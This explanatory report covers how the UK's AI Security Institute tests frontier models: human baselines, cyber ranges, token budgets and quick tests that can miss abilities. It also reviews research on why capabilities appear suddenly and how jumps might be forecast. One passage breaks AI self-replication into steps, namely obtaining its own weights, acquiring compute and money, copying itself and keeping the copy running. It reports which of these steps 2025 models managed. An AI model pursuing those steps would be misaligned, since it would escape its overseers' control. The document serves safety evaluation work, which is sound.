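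The scores would mean little without a human baseline. On AISI's questions, people with PhDs or equivalent professional experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, so a model that scores 50% outscores them in both. Models first passed the biology baseline at the beginning of 2024, and by late 2025 the best were about 60% above it. A baseline also depends on how testers obtain it, and a model can seem to overtake experts simply because they had too little time. *Early lessons* lists time, internet access and incentives to do well as factors.

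Answering questions well doesn't show that a model can carry out a task, so agent tasks give it tools and a goal. Many of these tasks are the capture-the-flag puzzles described earlier, which a computer can score. A more realistic test is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the model must carry out a long, multi-step attack. AISI listed ranges among its future plans in its 2025 research agenda and was using them by March 2026. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

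Dividing an attack into steps also avoids the false jumps in capability that all-or-nothing scoring can produce. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a model that completes 30 of 32 steps gets the same zero as one that completes none. In *Early lessons*, AISI therefore recommended partial credit or milestones, to show how close a model is to a dangerous ability before it gets there.

Results also depend on how testers combine repeated attempts. According to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an AISI post from October 2025, the main statistic in its pre-deployment tests is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* instead uses the average success rate, usually over ten attempts. A model that solved every task exactly once in ten attempts would have a pass@10 of 100% but an average success rate of 10%. Pass@k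 is better for early warning, since models often succeed at a task occasionally before they succeed reliably. The average is a better guide to what an ordinary user could expect. Neither shows how the model reached its answer or whether a software bug affected the run, so AISI also reads the transcripts.

Expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, can find things that nobody thought to put in an automated test. AISI's experts may check whether the model helps with the known steps of a particular crime, or start with a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. In cyber work, teams of security and AI specialists also look for the least human help an agent needs to complete a task. This is useful to track because a model that needs one hint today may need none in its next version. But red teaming takes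 so much effort that experts usually try each scenario only once, which makes it hard to tell a lucky success from a reliable one.

Human uplift studies measure whether people do a task better with a model than with existing tools such as internet search. In one AISI study, non-experts wrote instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 54% of the model group did. This is good evidence that the models helped people write the instructions, though people would still have to carry them out. AISI says that in separate internal studies, novices with access to a model also succeeded at difficult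 laboratory tasks.

Uplift studies are too slow and expensive to repeat for every model and every danger, but they help testers interpret the results of cheaper question-based tests. Once a study has shown how much a model with a certain score on those tests helps real people, testers can watch for that score in later models.

### Deciding which results matter

A higher score is a warning only if someone can connect it to possible harm. AISI does this through risk modelling, working out in detail how an ability could lead to harm. For cyberattacks, it identifies harmful scenarios with the National Cyber Security Centre and other security bodies. It then defines the abilities a model would need in each scenario and considers how much expertise the attacker would have to supply.

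The risk model affects the design of the test. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, prompts written by a professional hacker would be misleading, so AISI has suggested using prompts recorded from real novices. Tests also have to cover the whole scenario, because AISI found that the same model's performance can vary greatly from one area of cybersecurity to another. A poor score in one area is therefore little reassurance about the rest.

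For risks from AI systems that act without human direction, AISI has borrowed methods from the nuclear and aviation industries. One is fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a disaster and work backwards to the failures that would have to combine to cause it. AISI similarly divides its tests of self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, into steps. A model would have to obtain its own weights, obtain computing power, copy itself and then keep the copy running. In the third quarter of 2025, the best models did well at getting computing power and money but struggled with the later steps. Testers can learn more from these results than from a single overall score because they can see which improvements to watch for next.

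AISI also wants to set capability thresholds, which are specific, measurable abilities that indicate potentially severe risk and should lead to action when a model reaches them. In 2024 its goal was to attach a set of tests to each threshold and decide in advance which results would count as crossing it. Deciding in advance matters because a company or minister facing an inconvenient result will be tempted to argue that the danger starts at a slightly higher level of capability. But detailed risk models often rely on secret information about attackers, and AISI does not publish all of its methods, so outsiders have no good way to tell whether a threshold changed after the results came in.

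### Research on measurement and on the future

AISI's Science of Evaluations team tests the claims and statistical methods that the institute uses when it evaluates models, and develops better ones. The 2025 agenda lists disagreement over methods, immature tools and "haphazard data analysis" among the field's problems.

The team also wants to predict a new model's abilities before anyone tests it, using past results and facts about the model such as its architecture and training data. This information is scarce, so the team has been exploring hierarchical Bayesian models, which are statistical models that estimate many related quantities together so that each estimate draws on the others. For example, if a new model has attempted only five difficult cyber tasks, its results on easier tasks and the records of similar models can help narrow the estimate.

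This approach is sensible for ordinary progress, but it could hide a jump. A hierarchical statistical model tends to pull an extreme result towards the results of related AI models, especially when there are few data. This helps correct for luck, but it can also understate the result of a new AI model that really is different. AISI could avoid the problem by recording the statistical prediction before the test and comparing it with the raw result.

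A separate team, Strategic Awareness, looks further ahead. AISI's job advertisement *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* (2025) describes the team's mission as preparing government for the greatest challenges of "transformative AI". Its researchers study uncertain questions about the course of AI progress, track indicators and warning signals, and brief senior decision makers. They may use quantitative forecasts, test results, surveys or interviews with experts. Of AISI's teams, this one probably comes closest to the original promise to minimise surprise. Its forecasts would be valuable evidence of whether the government is getting better at anticipating AI, but outsiders cannot score them if they appear only in private briefs. The public *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns readers not to treat it as a forecast.

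### How a spending limit became a research question

AISI's work on test budgets shows how research can change the tests. An agent uses tokens as it works on a task, and tokens cost money, so testers normally limit how many it can use. For years these limits did little harm, because older models soon lost track of the task or failed to recover from a mistake, and a larger budget usually didn't help.

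In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this was no longer true. AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, had tested models released by the end of November 2025 with much larger token budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, and newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones.

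The average attempt at the highest limit cost about $10, and every attempt cost less than $60. That is a small sum for a government worried about attacks on its infrastructure, though the total rises quickly when testers run many tasks several times. The study covered only cyber tasks, and AISI could not determine exactly how much of the gain came from the models rather than the scaffold.

The Science of Evaluations team then tried large token budgets in other fields. In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported gains of about 25% on software engineering tests when the limit rose from one million to 10 million tokens. On a healthcare test, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether it works.

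The most worrying finding for early warning was that tests with a low limit underestimate newer models more, because those models gain more from a higher limit. Testers therefore can't correct every model's result by the same amount, and progress can look slower than it is.

As a result, AISI now tests frontier models at several token budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reports how success changes with the budget. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point beyond which extra tokens don't let a model complete harder tasks. This should help testers tell a weak model from one that ran out of tokens.

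Larger budgets made testing more expensive, and by August AISI was working on that problem too. Its *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that keeps running a test where the result is still uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind the tool, describes a trial on a typical test of 200 items with ten attempts at each. Across nine settings, the tool removed between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts, and the overall conclusions matched those of the full test. The tool stops less readily with weak models, whose rare successes matter most. This is right for early warning, because the first success on a dangerous task may be the only sign of what the next model will do regularly.

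The work also led AISI to start developing methods for predicting a model's performance at a large budget from runs with smaller budgets. If these methods work, a quick test could give some idea of the result of a slow one.

### Can quick tests miss the models that need slow ones?

If evaluators use quick tests to decide where to look more closely, and a quick test misses a new ability, nobody orders the slow test that would have found it. The institute would then have a reassuring result for a dangerous model, which may be worse than no result, since officials might relax.

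AISI's own work shows how this could happen. In its March study, it warned that a model with a 5% success rate at two million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. In a Tier 1 test capped at two million tokens, that model could easily have looked unremarkable. The trigger also fails on saturated tests. By May 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had success rates near 100% on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite.

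AISI largely accepts the objection. *Early lessons* said that automated tests alone could not support strong claims, and that it was an open question how far results from one tier could stand in for those from a higher one. It also warned of false negatives, where a test misses an ability the model has. The 2025 agenda says that quick cyber tests "often fail to capture the ceiling of model capabilities", so AISI also uses expert probing. Seven months later, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledged that AISI might be underestimating the most capable models, because it often could not fine-tune them, did not use as much computing power as possible and did not always build a special scaffold.

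Expert probing is a good answer only if the experts also examine models that looked ordinary in the quick tests. The most direct way to measure the problem would be to run the full set of tests on a random sample of those models. Learning much this way would take a while, because if AISI tested ten models and found no missed jump, the true rate of misses could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. But even one missed jump would let AISI learn from its own testers, rather than from an attack, that the triggers were too weak.

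### Systematic tests and systemic risks

The words "systematic" and "systemic" describe different parts of AISI's work. Testing is systematic when testers give the same tasks to one model after another so that they can compare the results. Systemic work studies how AI affects society as a whole, including the institutions and services that come to depend on it.

In October 2024, AISI began offering grants of up to £200,000 for research on systemic safety to researchers in universities, industry and civil society. It announced 20 recipients the following April. In 2025 it started its own programme on societal resilience, which aims to track how people and organisations use AI. The possible dangers it lists include markets that become unstable when many AI agents interact, essential services that rely on faulty AI output, and people who trust AI too much.

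This work can reveal changes that no test of a model would show. A bank that starts letting an agent make payments becomes more exposed to the agent's mistakes, even if the underlying model is a year old. Knowing where people rely on AI also helps officials judge how much damage a capability jump could do and whom they would need to warn. AISI found that one outage of CharacterAI, an AI companion service, increased posts per hour on a user forum more than thirtyfold. Many users described symptoms of withdrawal, such as anxiety and restlessness.

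Systemic monitoring usually provides less notice than a test before release, since researchers can't measure use until people start using a system, but it can still catch a change early in its spread. AISI studied more than 1,000 publicly listed connectors that let AI agents use financial tools, and sorted them by how much the agents could do without human help. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new connectors increasingly let agents carry out transactions as well as read and analyse data, with the sharpest increase in the last month. The study covered only public listings, so it does not show how many banks or traders had begun to use the connectors.

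## Why do some abilities appear suddenly?

Training compute, which AISI used to choose models for testing, is a poor guide to any particular skill. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) illustrated this in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* with three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (another name for weights) got less than 1% of the sums right. A model with 13 billion got 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. Yet loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls smoothly as models grow. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average for a season. One skill is a tiny part of everything a model does, so it can change abruptly without much effect on the average.

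A few months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called such skills emergent abilities and concluded that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models. One example is Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands a word's meaning in a particular sentence. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size. Its developers suspected the model's design or training objective and suggested building a different kind of model, but Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change when it was scaled up to 540 billion parameters.

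### Ten steps, all of them right

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps came from harsh scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a mistake at any of them ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Success rate per step | Ten-step task | 32-step task |
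|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 35% | 3% |
| 95% | 60% | 19% |
| 99% | 90% | 72% |

When a model improves steadily at each step, its success on the whole task therefore seems to rise suddenly, and the rise comes later and is steeper for longer tasks. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a ten-step task about once in a thousand attempts, so it would usually score zero on a test of 100 such tasks.

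Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted the wrong digits in each answer instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the sudden gains became smooth. When they added more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the correct option most likely. They also made image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

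This is strong evidence that many charts made progress look more abrupt than it was. But the practical jump remains, because risk often depends on whether a model can complete the whole task. An attack that fails at the last step may steal nothing. If a model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, its success rate on a ten-step attack rises from about one in three to about nine in ten, even if the steps improved smoothly.

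The smooth measure is more useful as a warning. A tester who sees the success rate per step climb from 80% to 90% can calculate what 95% would mean for the whole task. The tester needs to know the steps and be able to score each one, and the formula can still be wrong. A model will complete more tasks than p¹⁰ predicts if it repairs its mistakes, or if it makes them all on the same few difficult problems. Partial success can also be dangerous if a human accomplice can supply the missing step.

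Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that small models were already giving higher probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they could not tell from this at what size the scores would rise, or whether less strict scoring would smooth out every jump.

### Missing skills and loss thresholds

The formula also assumes that the model has some chance of succeeding at every step. If it lacks a skill that one step requires, its success rate on the whole task stays at zero, however well it does the other steps. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval problem that a model cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, the successive stages that process its input. Giving partial credit does not enable a model with too few layers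 to solve the problem.

Learning skills one at a time can also explain why overall loss falls so smoothly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, describes a theory in which models learn many separate skills, each perhaps abruptly. Some skills are useful for far more of the training text than others, so models learn them at different times, and the many small jumps add up to a smooth loss curve.

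An evaluator who suspects that a dangerous task depends on several skills can test each one separately and watch for the model to gain the last missing skill, as AISI does when it divides self-replication into steps. This works best when the required skills are known, as they are for the retrieval problem. Nobody can yet list the skills needed to discover a new kind of software flaw. Even a model that has all the required skills may fail to combine them.

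Training loss might reveal the threshold at which an ability appears. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores on 12 tests, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems, models stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

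Du and colleagues tested whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the threshold by looking at the probability that models gave to the correct exam answers. This probability can rise by tiny amounts, but it showed the same threshold. The evidence from the Brier score, which measures the squared error in a model's probabilities, was less clear because the score also improved somewhat before the threshold. They argue that such an improvement need not mean progress on the task. The results still make it hard to attribute the whole pattern to all-or-nothing scoring.

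Developers can predict loss quite well, so knowing the loss at which an ability appears would give them useful warning. But the threshold of 2.2 applies to one mixture of text, one model design and one tokenizer, so another developer would have to find its own. A threshold can also be found only after some model has crossed it, so an evaluator tracking loss wouldn't know which value to worry about for an ability that no model has yet shown.

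### Progress that tests cannot see

Sometimes a model improves internally for a long time before its test scores rise. In 2022, Power and colleagues trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The networks soon memorised the training examples but failed on new ones. After a long period with no apparent progress, they suddenly began to solve the new ones too. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

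Nanda and colleagues later analysed the finished networks and found that they added numbers using trigonometric identities. They then looked for traces of this method in earlier checkpoints. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the method had grown gradually throughout the flat period, and the scores jumped once it replaced the network's memorised answers. Researchers call a quantity that tracks such hidden growth a progress measure. Harsh scoring also plays a part, since *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that grokking looks much less striking when loss is plotted instead of accuracy.

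Language models show a similar pattern when they learn to copy. If a text contains "A B C" and later "A B", components called induction heads can use the earlier passage to predict C. In models that Olsson and colleagues studied, these heads formed during a short stretch of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The models' ability to learn from earlier text improved sharply at the same time, while the overall loss showed only a small bump.

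Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether a simpler component could give warning of this change. He trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seed, which determines chance elements such as the starting weights. In every model, a component that attends to the previous token formed before copying appeared, giving a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15% of the training run. The best warning from the training loss came only 50 steps ahead. But when Howe designed a language in which the simpler component was useful for something else, it gave false alarms in all ten models that he had prevented from learning to copy. Also requiring an early sign in the model's behaviour removed the false alarms.

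Some abilities may appear without warning. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) presents a mathematical theory of a single component learning to copy. In this theory, the ability appears discontinuously as training data increases, with no earlier signal. A single component is a drastic simplification, and Howe did find a signal in working networks, but an evaluator still can't assume that every ability has a visible precursor.

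It is also unclear how much of this applies to frontier models. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites recent work that found grokking during large-scale pretraining, with different abilities appearing at different times, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* finds no study showing that the numerical results carry over from small networks to large-scale pretraining. In nearly all the demonstrations it covers, researchers identified the early sign after seeing the finished ability, then searched old checkpoints for it. Howe made some of his predictions before training the models, which is much better evidence, but the models were tiny and he already knew how copying works. To use the method to anticipate hacking ability, an evaluator would need access to a model's weights during training and some idea of what to look for inside it.

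### Luck between training runs

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* proposes that the jump is real but partly due to chance. The researchers trained 200 small models of each size, differing only in their random seed, to add numbers of up to 35 digits. They then tested the models on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model of each size could therefore have seen several failures followed by a sudden success.

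The split remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous measure of error. They also found a split in a language model. They randomly reset the last layers of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model with 500 million parameters, and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the right format, while others scored 25% or more, which is at least as good as guessing. A version with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format consistently.

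An evaluator could therefore train several small models and track the share that succeeds, which may start to rise well before a typical run succeeds, but doing this at the frontier would be far too expensive. A study by van der Wal and colleagues, described in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also found that most abilities appeared at similar stages across runs with different random seeds, though a few runs differed substantially. Luck probably explains some jumps, but there is little reason to think it explains most.

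### Sudden gains from reinforcement learning

A model's abilities can also jump after pretraining, without the model becoming any larger. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If the program rewards only complete success, a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a sudden jump on puzzles in a programming language that the researchers had invented, which no model could have seen before. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Training with all-or-nothing rewards did not help. The researchers then rewarded each test that a program passed, which taught the model enough to succeed very occasionally, and switched back to all-or-nothing rewards. For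 about 450 training steps, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then it found the key strategy, and its success rate rose to nearly 100%.

The choice of training problems helps determine whether such a plateau occurs. Huang, Wen and colleagues studied this mathematically and by training models to multiply numbers of different lengths in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026). When the problems became harder in small stages, success at each length made the next one learnable, and the model improved steadily. When there were large gaps in difficulty, the model stalled for long periods and then improved suddenly, or never got past the gap. An evaluator who knew which problems a company was using could look for these gaps, though the paper's theory concerns a very simple network that can already perform each basic operation.

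*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the odds of a jump before training. The models played puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stopped working and they had to switch to another. Of 210 training runs, 138 did not learn to switch for any of the nine rules tested, 53 learned to switch for all nine, and only 19 fell in between. Training grouped attempts at the same problem, and the best predictor of a jump was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch tools and succeed. A run had about a 10% chance of a jump when that number was 10, 50% when it was about 35, and 90% when it was 80.

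Suppose one model succeeds on one attempt in 1,000 and another on one in 10,000. A test of 100 attempts will probably give both a score of zero. If a company then trains each model on 5,000 groups of 16 attempts, the better model can expect about 79 groups with at least one success and the weaker one about eight. By this rule, the better model will very probably learn the skill and the weaker one probably won't. The researchers confirmed that a larger budget can change the outcome. After they increased the budget four- to eightfold, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before, almost exactly as predicted from the count.

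These models had at most 85 million parameters, and the number of groups needed changed with the training method. Still, the principle suggests that evaluators should measure rare successes instead of rounding them down to zero. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) supports this: models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards.

Checkpoints with the same score before reinforcement learning can still gain very different amounts from it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best from the other reached 55%. Some runs from checkpoints late in the model's training improved a great deal even when the rewards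 were random, which suggests that the model already had much of the ability but was not using it. Evaluators could run a little reinforcement learning on a checkpoint to see what it could learn to do with little training, but they would need permission to train it.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or mainly makes existing ones more reliable. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows mathematically that, in the worst case, a model may need exponentially many rewarded attempts to improve much on its starting point. The puzzle experiment by Sun and colleagues shows that partial credit can sometimes avoid this problem. Reinforcement learning also produced a large gain in a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, which *KARL* (2026) trained as an agent that searches for information. The trained model did better with two attempts than the original had with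 sixteen, but sixteen attempts are too few to show that the original could never have solved the same problems.

Improvement is easier to predict once it is under way. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve in which success rises slowly, then steeply, and levels off. But the fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 hours of processor time, so they are little help in predicting when a flat run will start to improve. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), fitted curves gave reliable predictions for mathematics up to about twice the compute already used, but less reliable ones for coding and planning. A doubling of compute may cover only a short part of a company's training plan.

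### Small changes in data, faster changes in research

New training data can cause a jump while barely increasing training compute. The developers of OLMo 2 first trained it on about 3.9 trillion tokens, mostly from the web, and then switched to a smaller, carefully chosen mixture. Mao and colleagues found that its arithmetic score rose from 2.5% to 13.5% after 5 billion tokens of the new mixture, before any reinforcement learning. Those tokens increased the amount of training text by about 0.1%, so a rule that triggers tests when compute rises by some large factor would not have triggered any.

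Removing training data can keep an ability from appearing. O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological hazards out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that the models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, and that the ability was hard to restore even with deliberate retraining. Evaluators should therefore ask when a company adds or removes data about a dangerous subject, and test the model again soon afterwards. The OLMo and filtering experiments used models far smaller than today's frontier models, but this advice takes little effort to follow.

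AI that speeds up AI research could produce jumps even if every improvement were gradual. A company could try more ideas in the same number of months, so each new model would include more improvements than the last. Suppose a company releases a model every six months and its research suddenly becomes twice as fast. Each release will then contain a year's progress at the old rate, and a forecast based on the old trend will fall another six months behind each time.

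The evidence for this acceleration comes from the frontier, unlike most of the evidence on sudden gains. It includes METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled. Evaluators could track how much research AI systems do without close human direction, and how much less compute a company needs each quarter to reach the same score. They could also compare a company's internal models with its released ones, since a widening gap would mean the next release is likely to look like a jump. All of this depends on companies agreeing to share the information.

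## Can a jump be predicted from weaker models?

A company training a large model can sometimes predict its abilities well, because it has smaller models built in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early success. While GPT-4 was still in training, the company forecast how well it would do on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. It tested smaller models that had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, and fitted the formula

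−(average log of the pass rate) = a × C^(−k)

where C is training compute and the smaller models' results determine a and k. It then extended the curve to GPT-4. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training ended. It called the forecast for the third-easiest group very accurate and the others almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

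The thousandfold extrapolation is impressive, but OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and fitted its forecast only to problems that every smaller model solved at least once in many attempts. It was therefore predicting how much an ability that its small models already had would improve. Governments worry more about problems that weaker models seem unable to solve, and researchers have tried several ways of forecasting progress on those.

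### Counting very rare successes

An ordinary test can give a score of zero to a model that occasionally succeeds. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, proposed a simple remedy called PassUntil. The tester keeps sampling answers to a problem until the model has produced r correct ones, usually one or two, and then calculates

success rate = r ÷ K

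where K is the number of answers sampled. To avoid sampling forever, the tester gives up after about 100,000 answers.

The forecast comes from a link between success and loss. A model writes an answer one token at a time, so its chance of writing the whole answer is the product of its chances of getting each token right. If the loss on every token falls towards zero as the same power of the model's size N, the success rate P follows

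P = exp(−c × N^(−α))

log(−log P) = log c − α log N

Taking logarithms of the first line twice gives the second, which is straight, so a researcher can extend it to a larger model. Suppose a model with 100 million parameters succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and one with a billion parameters succeeds once in 100. If the line continues, a model with 10 billion parameters will succeed once in ten attempts, and one with 100 billion about once in three. An ordinary test would detect no ability in the smallest model, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly in larger ones.

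Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and predicted the largest model's results from the smaller ones, fitting a separate curve to each problem. On HumanEval, the forecast for one series was 5.987% and the actual success rate was 5.990%. This was the best of four predictions; two others were 2% to 3% off, and a forecast for guessing film titles from emojis was 19% too high. The target was also fairly close in scale to the largest model used in the fit, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Because training text grew with model size, the target used about 2.6 times as much compute.

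The straight line failed on tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from a few examples. On five of eight such tasks, performance accelerated as models grew, so extending the early line would have underestimated it. On the other three, the smallest models produced no correct answer even in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues proved that a need for several steps cannot explain the acceleration, because if each step follows the formula, the hardest step eventually limits performance and growth slows. They suspect that larger models switch to a better internal method, as happens in grokking, but they describe their check of this idea as superficial. If they are right, a small model's rare successes may come from a method that larger models no longer use.

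*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much weaker the small models can be. It backtested forecasts on Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The forecasts used checkpoints trained with less and less compute to predict how the model trained with the most compute would do on school mathematics problems. Forecasts of pass@1 and pass@100 were reliable only when the best checkpoint in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. Forecasts of pass@10,000 needed about a thirtieth. OpenAI's forecast extrapolated across a larger gap in compute, but it covered a chosen subset of problems and used training methods that the company had designed to scale predictably.

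Schaeffer and colleagues also replaced compute with the probability a model assigns to a correct written solution. The resulting formula barely changed when they fitted it to models with 100,000 times less compute than the target. However, its forecasts were no more accurate overall. To use it for a model that does not exist yet, an evaluator would first have to forecast that probability.

Finding rare successes is cheap when an answer is a few lines of code, but much more expensive for agents. AISI's longest cyber runs cost an average of $10 per attempt, so 100,000 attempts at a single task would cost $1 million. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this problem by estimating success over very many attempts from a total of 10,000 samples. The method needs a program that can mark every answer, and it doesn't work on multiple-choice questions,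 where lucky guesses obscure real ability.

### Finetuning a small model to reveal a later ability

If a small model never succeeds, an evaluator can train it on the task and see how much help it needs. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, turned this into a forecast. They first described emergence with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

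score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's loss, B is the score from guessing, and A is the slope after the bend. E, the quantity to predict, is the loss at which the ability appears.

Finetuning on examples of a task made the ability appear in weaker models, which have a higher loss. More examples moved the bend further. Snell and colleagues found that this movement followed

E = k × (log D)^α + C

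where D is the number of examples and k, α and C are constants. They finetuned many checkpoints on different amounts of data and fitted both formulas together. They then extended the curve back to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains. This gives the loss at which a model should manage the task without any finetuning.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. Its 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored at or close to chance on four benchmarks, and its larger models did better. Using only the small checkpoints, they predicted the bend to within 0.1 units of loss on all four. A margin that small can still correspond to a large difference in model size. When they later applied the method to Llama 2, a difference of 0.15 separated the existing 70-billion-parameter model from a hypothetical one with about 325 billion.

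They then removed the best of the small checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. The last column of the table converts their results into time, assuming the compute used for the largest models keeps growing fivefold a year.

| Benchmark | Extra compute before the ability appeared | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 4.3 times | 11 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 10 months |
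| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times | 5 months |

Even five months' warning would be useful to a government that otherwise sees a model a few weeks before release. But a company can shorten that warning by increasing compute faster than the trend or improving its training data. The forecasts were also somewhat erratic. On GSM8K, one failed even though forecasts from both weaker and stronger checkpoints succeeded.

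Snell and colleagues tried a harder prediction with the Llama 2 models, which almost never solved the programming problems in a benchmark called APPS. Even the largest model solved only 0.16% of them. The researchers predicted that the ability to solve them would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but they could not check this because Llama 2 has no model of that size.

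To finetune a model on a dangerous ability, the evaluator would need a set of worked examples, often at least a few hundred, and would be deliberately teaching the model to do harm. Snell and colleagues warn that finetuning may help less when an agent has to combine many skills, as in a long cyberattack. They don't know whether finetuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that is already there.

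### Using many companies' models at once

Finetuning requires access to a model's weights, and the extrapolation works best within one family. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used published models from many developers. They began with the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

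Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so the table contains less independent information than it seems to. Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis, which replaces many related scores with a few weighted averages, called components, that preserve most of the differences between models. Three components captured about 97% of the variation. The first, which reflects general ability, captured nearly 80%, and the other two emphasised reasoning and programming.

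To predict a new task, they fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the three components:

score = σ(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + b), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

S₁ to S₃ are a model's component scores, and the weights w and the constant b come from the fit. Steady progress can look sudden on this curve. If the sum in brackets rises in equal steps from −6 to −3, 0 and 3, the predicted score goes from 0.2% to 5%, 50% and 95%.

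Within each family, the components rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. Some families got more ability from the same compute than others, so raw compute predicts poorly across companies. The component scores avoid this problem because they measure what each model can already do.

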